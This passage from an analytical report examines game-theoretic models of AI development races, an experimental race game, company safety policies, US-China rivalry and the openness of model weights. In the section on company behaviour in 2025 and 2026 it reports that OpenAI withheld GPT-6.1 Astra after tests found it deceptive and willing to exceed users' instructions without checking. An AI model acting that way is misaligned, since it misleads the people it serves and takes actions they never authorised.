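A π of 0.1 means that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With that π and an α of 3, the probability is 6.7 percent for two developers, 6.1 percent for three and below 5 percent for five. If α is 30 instead, the probability is about 42 percent for two developers and 39 percent for three.

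More competitors lower the risk here because each developer gains less from a little extra recklessness. A developer that loosens its restrictions by 1 percent improves its chance of winning by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is 0.25α with one rival and 0.16α with four. Its potential loss hardly changes, because it values its own survival just as much however many others would die too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a developer's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which becomes less likely with every new rival.

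Polborn's result requires that even the keenest developer would refuse a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. It also describes only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, whatever the number of developers, because a developer gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if every rival has dropped theirs. In the model, risk depends only on the least restricted system, so an extra AI at the same level of restriction adds no risk. That is reasonable if one unknown fact about the technology decides whether all such systems are safe, but less reasonable if each company can make its own mistakes.

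### Gan's contest for a prize

Gan adds time to the model. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. More capability research brings very powerful AI sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. Its sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). If H is 1.39, that probability is 75 percent.

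Slowing down usually reduces H, and Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. A developer accepts the delay only if V reaches a minimum size, its hurdle, so a high hurdle means a fast race.

The hurdle has three ingredients. The first is impatience, since a payoff loses a fraction r of its value for each month it is delayed. The second is competition for a commercial prize, in which each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by a factor that depends on κ, the sensitivity of the contest. The prize makes up a share π of the N developers' total final value. If the developers start even, arriving a month earlier gains a developer κ(N − 1)π/N, mostly by taking it from its rivals.

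The third ingredient is the hazard externality. If one developer of N slows down by a month, the industry's hazard falls by only V/N, because the other systems are as dangerous as before. The developer also leaves out the benefit to its rivals, so it delays only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's example has three developers, with r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, everyone arrives together, nobody's odds change, and all the systems become safer at once. The hurdle is then r, which is one thirty-third as high.

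| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research (%) | Length of the transition (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Five, racing | 12.5 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The risk stops rising at four developers because each is already spending 95 percent of its computing power on research, the most it can when 5 percent must go to safety. Under the common rule, the risk is 6 percent with the same safety share, and 4.1 percent only if every developer also raises that share to 25 percent.

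The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The result for three racing developers is therefore an assumption. Gan uses the model to calculate how the risk changes from there when the number of developers changes or a common rule applies.

Another assumption in the table is that each developer's system carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so at a given pace of research five systems are together no more dangerous than two. This isolates the effect of competition on behaviour, but it is an odd description of the world, because five companies training dangerous systems have more chances to lose control of one than two do.

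Gan also considers a fixed hazard for each system. The hurdle then rises from 7.5 percent a month for two developers to 8.3 percent for three, but falls to 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. Beyond three, each developer does slightly less research as competitors join. The total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which run from one developer to five.

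Comparing two developers with five shows the reason. The hurdle is the same in both cases, so research moves at the same pace, but five dangerous systems carry two and a half times the hazard of two. Gan's other results imply that the probability of catastrophe is between 51 and 60 percent with two developers and between 83 and 90 percent with five, even though the developers race no harder.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

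Policies can weaken the two causes of racing separately. When customers can easily switch to a better model, the prize depends less on arriving first, which weakens the contest. Liability for harm to others can weaken the externality. Gan removes each cause in turn for the three developers.

| What drives the developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
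|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large.

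The contest matters less if the initial danger is lower. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe in the race at 25 percent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent, and the externality accounts for more of it. A funder who thinks the risk is moderate therefore has more reason to work on liability than one who thinks it is extreme. The common rule in this model is the best one only for the developers. It leaves out everyone else's losses, so the best rule for the world could be stricter still.

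The model has other limits. The developers can't change pace when they see a rival pull ahead or slow down, and they earn nothing from customers during the race. If the transition would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes three developers settle on spending half their computing power on research. The race in that case is even faster if κ stays at 0.075.

### Where the models agree, and what decides the size of the effect

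In all four models, rivalry makes developers less careful than they would be under a rule that bound them all, and none gives a reason to expect competition alone to produce safety. The models predict different effects from further competitors mainly because they differ on how much of the extra danger a developer takes into account. In Gan's main case and in Armstrong and colleagues' model without knowledge of capability, that share shrinks with every new rival. In Polborn's model, it stays nearly the same, but the gain from recklessness shrinks.

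The size of the effect depends heavily on how decisive the contest is, meaning how much a little extra speed or carelessness improves a developer's chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same in a model of states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where races were usually more dangerous when a small lead brought a large advantage.

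The next table compares the effect of decisiveness with the effect of the number of competitors in the three models that give probabilities. The last column shows the result of halving the advantage from cutting corners or going faster, which means doubling µ for Armstrong and colleagues, halving κ for Gan and halving α for Polborn. The first row uses µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, and the last row uses α = 30 and π = 0.1.

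| Probability of catastrophe (%) | Two developers | Three developers | Three developers, half as decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| Gan | 53 | 75 | 49 |
| Polborn | 42 | 39 | 24 |

In every row, making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk more than removing the third developer would. The difference is small in Gan's model and large in the other two, and in Polborn's model removing a developer slightly raises the risk. The inputs are invented, so the exact figures don't matter much. But if the two options cost about the same, a funder who is unsure which model is right has a better case for reducing the reward for being first than for reducing the number of developers.

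We don't know how decisive the real contest will be. On the public market, small leads have not lasted in 2026, as Google's recovery in September showed, and customers can switch suppliers. A race to automate AI research could be far more decisive if the first developer to succeed used its automated researchers to move further ahead. An extra competitor would then be more dangerous in both Gan's model and Armstrong and colleagues' model, even if it does little harm in today's market.

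The models also treat developers as equal, or equal on average, although real developers are not. A company nine months behind the leaders puts little pressure on them, so the effective number of developers predicts how hard they will race better than a plain count does. But if each system carries its own hazard, that company adds a full share of risk once its models become dangerous, so a plain count is the right measure for that risk.

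## Judging whether developers will race or hold back

In most of the models in the previous section, developers choose a plan once and keep to it. Real companies can change speed when a rival does. So companies that would all lose from a catastrophe might hold back together, even if no law required it, provided each expects the others to do the same.

### When two rivals can hold back together

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two self-interested firms would do this. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, so at g = 0.5 safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed.

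There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A pause does not end the risk immediately, because the existing system stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

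Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait. Once they are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of a race that starts at the threshold.

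| Effective hazard | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. The upper limit is the profit growth, (1 − g)α, that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety when its rival will race regardless. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even alone.

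Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm at the threshold has a small lead. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, its expected payoff is 0.340, 1.5 percent less.

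If the rival catches up and then paces too, the model's formulas give a payoff of 0.370, which is 7 percent more than racing. A leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same. Doubt about the rival is the obstacle in this example, and a little reassurance would overcome it.

A leader has less reason to wait when the hazard is lower. At an effective hazard of 0.6, which is still between the limits, the same leader would get 0.385 by racing and 0.370 by waiting, even if it were certain that the rival would then pace. Two level firms would both prefer pacing at that hazard, because neither would have a lead to give up. Close competitors may therefore find it easier to hold back together than a leader and a follower would.

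### What makes restraint more likely

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing in this model. The effect of safety progress is easiest to see when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, so the next table uses a constant hazard of 0.3, with α and β as before.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3 |
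|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

Faster safety research makes firms more willing to wait because they give up less growth. Funding it may therefore change how developers behave as well as how safe their systems are. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can still be an equilibrium if the level of danger is low enough, however close safety progress comes to full speed.

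When the hazard grows during a race, an impatient firm is more likely to race because it gives little weight to the most dangerous period, which comes later. A start-up that needs to impress investors within a year may therefore race in conditions where a company with secure funding would not.

The "low" risk at which firms only race is low compared with their profits but can still be terrible for everyone else. With a constant hazard of 0.3, two firms that race have a 26 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time and a 95 percent chance within ten. If the firms also counted the harm to other people, they would hold back more readily.

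If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Two companies that would agree to hold back this year might therefore refuse after two more years of racing.

When both firms would be better off holding back than racing, a threat can keep them from racing. Each holds back as long as the other does, and races forever if the other starts. This works only if they can see each other's progress soon enough, which may be difficult because companies can hide their best models.

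The model leaves out some of the difficulties of holding back. It assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend on it, and that a firm that pauses can restart at once without having lost staff or investors. It also includes only two firms, while in practice a third that kept racing could spoil an arrangement between the other two. Fudenberg and Koh's result is best read as a reason to take voluntary restraint seriously, not as an estimate of how likely restraint is in the real industry.

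### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

A company also has to decide when to release a finished system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release now or spend one period testing first. Each system is either safe or unsafe. Release reveals which it is, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period of harm. Testing never labels a safe system unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one.

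A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market if its system proves safe. Choi and colleagues give several possible reasons: users' data helps improve the model, a better model speeds up the firm's research, and switching is troublesome for customers.

Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs its owner 1 in liability, and each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early on its own expects to earn 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, in the first period. If testing is perfect, the two firms would earn more in total by waiting. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps. In the next table, the two systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe.

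| Share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from being first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.135 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.09 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 60% | 0.045 | Both wait |

At 80 percent, the gain from being first is larger than the loss of 0.10, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 70 percent, a firm would not release alone. But if both release, they split the market and each firm's expected loss is only 0.05, so a firm that expects its rival to release will release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

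Developers are more tempted to release early when their technology is similar, because their systems are then more likely to be safe or unsafe together. A head start is valuable only if both systems prove safe, since otherwise there is no rival to keep out of the market. If the two risks were independent, the expected gain at an 80 percent share would fall from 0.135 to about 0.06, and both developers waiting would also become a possible outcome.

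Firms can also wait, hoping a rival will release first. Suppose testing catches only three quarters of unsafe systems, each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. As before, either both systems are safe or both are unsafe, so a firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens when the other releases.

| A firm's payoff | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
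|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Firm waits | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases. Their combined earnings would be higher if one of them released, so Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The outcome may still be good for everyone else. When the harm to society is large, welfare is usually highest if neither firm releases before testing.

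If profit and liability are equal, competition distorts the firms' release decisions only when a system is more likely to be unsafe than safe. At lower risk, early release is profitable on average, so the firms would release early even without competition. As the probability that the system is unsafe rises above 50 percent, the main problem changes from premature release to waiting for a rival. Above about 73 percent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

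Choi and colleagues agree with Fudenberg and Koh that greater danger can make hasty rivals cautious. But a company can learn from its rival's mistake only if it survives that mistake. Such learning is realistic when a model leaks customers' data or deceives its users, but it doesn't help against an irreversible loss of control or an accident inside a company before release.

### What people did in an experimental race

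Both models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in the game described in the opening section, where unsafe rounds bring faster progress. After each round, players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

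The prize was worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they chose the unsafe option. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis of 338 participants, players chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

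The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results. Players in that group chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, which suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large. But 69 percent of that group's players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk. An analysis that allowed for nationality, age and sex found no significant difference between the groups.

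An exploratory search for patterns found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had done so. When a player had just played safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. The link was weaker in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

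The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

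Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one. Participants who took risks also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both companies and many other people.

Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them either safer or more reckless. The players were anonymous strangers who could not talk to each other and could earn a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session. A company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect, and its executives can explain a slowdown to their rivals. It also has investors, and it may believe that losing the race would destroy the business. The finding that people match a rival's behaviour is the most likely to carry over to companies, because experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have often found the same thing. A funder can learn almost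 nothing from the percentages about how often a company would skip a safety test.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public evidence shows that companies are moving fast without showing whether fear of a rival is the reason.

Frequent releases are ambiguous evidence of a race. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It had planned another Astra model for October. A race could explain such short intervals, but so could faster programming with AI tools, or a shift from a few large releases to many small ones. If a company brought a launch forward just after a rival's announcement, that would be stronger evidence of a race.

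Less time for safety testing is stronger evidence of a race, though it also has other explanations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they had before. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can do some of the same work in less time, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

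Companies' own safety policies give the most direct evidence because they cite rivals as a reason to change safety commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework for dangerous capabilities allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to withhold a dangerous model in cases where competitors had nearly caught up.

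These clauses resemble the strategy of holding back only while the other firm does. They could support restraint if every company were sure its rivals would keep their safeguards. But they also allow one company's decision to affect what the rest do. If a fourth developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, all three leaders might loosen theirs, even if none of them had wanted to.

In a recent case of a company holding back, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had intended to put it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after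 internal safety tests* (2026).

Not releasing the model probably put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Gangwar reported that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in the public rankings, and Google drew level two days later. A company that always put speed first would have released the model.

But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its business as much as the public. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market seven weeks later, so the sacrifice was fairly short. The case shows that a leading company will hold back a model with serious faults while its rivals advance. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so for a year, or if most of the danger fell on others.

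On balance, the three leading companies seem to be racing more than holding back. A reasonable starting estimate is a 70 percent chance that fear of rivals will make them substantially faster or less careful over the next two or three years. The estimate is not higher because they have held back at least once and their leaders have publicly supported pacing.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

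A race between companies and a race between countries need separate estimates. The three leading developers are all American, so they could race each other even if China had no AI industry. The United States could also bind all three with one law, without China's agreement.

Many American officials say that a national race is under way. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance its main goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not fully match people's. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese-controlled AI. The view is found in both parties, since the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has also warned about falling behind China.

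The best argument for this view is that AI may soon be able to improve itself. The first country with such an AI could use it to build a better one, and so on, until its rival could no longer catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, noting that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be able to dominate the world. Others doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that a country could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

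Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the competition has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when somebody landed there, but a country with the best AI this year still has to compete next year. On their account, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or stopping it from ever doing AI research again, which few people who talk about winning the race say they want.

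They also argue that a lead is hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, last for decades. Those technologies depend on factories and skills that are difficult to copy, whereas AI methods spread easily.

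The main difficulty for this argument is that self-improving AI might give the leader a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require progress to keep accelerating, but that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader down. Their reply is plausible but unproven, and a leader with far more chips might still extend its lead.

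Governments can race even if there is no finish line. Safety depends on whether each government hurries because it fears the other, and even an unfounded fear can make it hurry. Arbel and Tokson accept that talk of a race can help create one. If the United States removes safety rules to stay ahead, China may see that as a threat and speed up too, and American officials can then cite China's response as proof that they were right.

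The United States is already racing, at least in official policy, but it is much less certain that China is. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking it. Chinese companies are certainly trying to catch up, but that is ordinary competition unless fear of the United States makes them or their government give up precautions. A fair starting estimate of the chance that both countries will race in the next two or three years is about 40 percent. That estimate should rise quickly if the Chinese government begins to talk and spend as the American one does.

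### Signs that should change the estimate

How far a funder revises an estimate after a new event should depend on how much more likely that event is under one explanation than the other. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a race at 70 percent, and another leading company then withholds a strong model. If a company would be twice as likely to do that when it was not racing, the odds of a race fall from 7:3 to 7:6, and the estimate falls to 54 percent. If companies withhold weak models equally often whether or not they are racing, the funder should not change the estimate when a company withholds one.

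Some signs are hard to interpret. A growing lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but also more to lose if it waits and a rival catches up. Speeches in favour of caution are easy to make, so they should count for less than a delayed product. The signs below are more useful.

These should raise the estimate:

- A developer weakens a safeguard and names a rival's progress as the reason.
- A developer brings a launch forward within days of a rival's announcement and cuts testing to do it.
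- A company releases a model that failed its own safety tests.
- Customers stay with the first company to offer a new ability, even after others match it.
- Capability moves further ahead of what safety researchers can test or control.
- A government exempts its developers from safety rules because of a foreign rival.
- China's government makes superintelligence a national goal and directs scarce chips to one project.

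These should lower it:

- A developer delays a strong model while it is level with its rivals or behind them, especially if the delay lasts for months.
- One company slows down and a competitor then slows down too, even though it could have taken the lead.
- Customers switch easily, so that a company loses little by releasing a few months late.
- A serious accident at one company leads the others to postpone similar systems.
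- Safety methods improve fast enough that developers would not have to wait long for them.
- The American and Chinese governments each keep a costly safety rule after the other has had a chance to exploit it.

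## Judging what openness does to the competition

Bostrom treats openness as several choices, each a matter of degree. His 2017 list includes source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The list should now also include model weights, which people argue about most. A funder should forecast these choices separately because each helps different people.

### Who gains from each kind of openness

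Open weights help users most. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, the main advantages are that users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. Attackers get the same advantages. Rival developers gain less, because the weights are the result of training and don't show how to repeat it.

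Published code and methods are more useful to rivals, who can apply them to their own next model. The publisher also benefits, because researchers like to build a reputation and prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom points out that this gives a company competing for talent a selfish reason to be open.

Safety findings benefit everyone who would be hurt by a catastrophe. Bostrom considers openness about them clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much other information. That condition can be hard to meet. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product, so publishing the technique may help a rival catch up.

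Openness about goals and governance lets rivals and the public judge what a developer would do if it won. Developers mind losing less when they find a rival's goals acceptable, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who mind losing less take fewer risks. But any developer can claim to have good goals, and Bostrom suggests stronger commitments, such as rivals owning shares in each other. News of progress, by contrast, can either ease a race or intensify it.

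### How shared methods shrink a lead

Bostrom's main argument against openness concerns code and methods. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them come mostly from computing power and data. More groups can then get close to the frontier, which shrinks the leader's advantage and makes it harder for the leader to accept safety measures that take time or reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, for example, a developer could use it without losing the lead only if its rivals were far behind.

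A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. Suppose each developer near the frontier independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

The argument is weaker when computing power is very unequal, as it is now. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. Two years is much longer than most measured lags between models, but the founders' view fits the point that a developer can know a method and lack the chips to use it fully.

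Publishing a method ten years before the critical period does little to tighten the final race, because the method would probably have spread by then anyway. Bostrom therefore considers an organisation that starts open and closes later. But rivals can't count on sharing the benefits of advanced AI if the organisation can change its mind. OpenAI, for example, started with openness as part of its identity and now keeps its best weights private.

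### What openness might prevent

Openness could reduce the chance that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. If many developers have similar systems, no single company can easily dominate the rest. This was one of OpenAI's original reasons for openness.

But openness can also help a small group win. Suppose advanced AI needs three discoveries, and a group's small chance of making each one is proportional to its size. A group ten times as large as another is then a thousand times as likely to make all three by itself. If other people have already published two, the larger group is only ten times as likely to make the last one. Bostrom concludes that openness's effect on the competition depends on whether ideas or hardware limit progress. When hardware is scarce, shared ideas give more influence to companies and governments that already have money and chips.

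The effect on the diversity of AI systems is also uncertain. More developers could mean more kinds of system, some of which might contain one that went wrong. But developers who build on the same code may copy the same flaw. In an invented example, each of three systems has a 20 percent chance of a dangerous flaw:

| Chance of a flaw (%) | Separate designs | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one system | 49 | 20 |
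| In all three systems | 0.8 | 20 |

Sharing a good design is safer if one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but separate designs are safer if two sound systems could contain a flawed one. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, so diversity of designs is a poor reason to support or oppose openness.

### Why publishing everything could end a race

Gan's ideal form of openness, in which developers publish every capability finding immediately, leads to a more favourable conclusion. Suppose three equal developers share one frontier. If one does more research, all three reach very powerful AI sooner. That developer can't get ahead, so working faster doesn't improve its chance of winning the commercial prize.

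A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard. With a shared frontier, its research is a third of the total effort, so speeding up brings arrival forward by only a third as much. The developer then weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the hazard, and makes the same choice as if it weighed the whole of each.

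With N developers and an average research share of z, each one's payoff is:

U = e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

H and r are the cumulative hazard and the developers' impatience, as before, and T is the time until very powerful AI. Π is the prize, and B is what a developer is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Research can't change the last bracket and changes the other two terms equally for every developer. All developers therefore prefer the same pace, at which one more month of delay reduces the hazard by exactly r.

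This is also the pace a common rule would set, so the risk falls just as far as under such a rule. The condition for the best pace doesn't include N, so new developers would not restart the race as long as they published everything too. Bostrom's worry about having many developers at the frontier would then be much weaker.

### Why partial openness can still make a race worse

Gan identifies three ways in which real publication differs from this ideal, and they account for most of the disagreement with Bostrom.

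Delaying publication restores some of the competition. If developers publish six months late, one of them can be up to six months ahead. Under Gan's formula, a six-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent, while a one-month lead raises it only to 35 percent.

Developers may also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to rush that work. Releasing weights doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can publish a finished model while hiding its training methods and future plans.

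The remaining difficulty is that if American companies published everything, Chinese developers could use the findings without publishing their own. American companies could avoid this by sharing only with each other, provided they could stop the findings from leaking abroad.

In Bostrom's open world, developers still have leads, but short ones. A developer that is two months ahead has a lead to protect and rivals close enough to take it. In Gan's ideal, nobody has a lead. Moving from secrecy to partial openness could therefore make a race worse, even if complete openness would end it.

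Even immediate publication would not solve the problem of careless developers. Gan's developers all want to survive and make the same calculation. At the pace they prefer, the three put an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, which adds up to 0.18 percent of one developer's computing power. One careless developer that used 0.2 percent would exceed that total even if the other two stopped. It could also use everyone else's findings.

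The industry is much closer to partial openness than to the ideal, so a funder should give more weight to Bostrom's argument when judging a single company's decision to publish its methods. Gan's result is more useful for judging a binding agreement to share everything, if one ever becomes realistic.

### Who releases weights in late 2026

The three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their best models private. Scientific American describes this as the general practice of American AI companies. Some of them also release the weights of weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the open model scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150.

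Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. A company's past openness is therefore weak evidence that its next model will be open.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But Chinese companies disagree about openness, sometimes internally. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a split at Moonshot, where researchers favoured open release and the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 private, then announced in July that Qwen-3.8 would be open.

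These reversals make the trend hard to predict. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that commercial pressure was pushing Chinese companies away from open models and that the state was unlikely to pay for continued openness. Three months later, Moonshot announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest models in the world.

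DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 did much to establish the present pattern by showing that a Chinese company could publish a model close to the best American ones. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had kept its models closed but later began to release the weights of some of its best ones.

R1's direct economic effect was smaller. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Open models have therefore become much more useful since R1, though closed models have also advanced.

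### How far behind the open models are

Four sources give measurements of the lag that can be compared: Epoch AI, AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a newer estimate for cyberattack skills.

| Source | What the tests covered | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
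| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, July 2026 | 4–7 |
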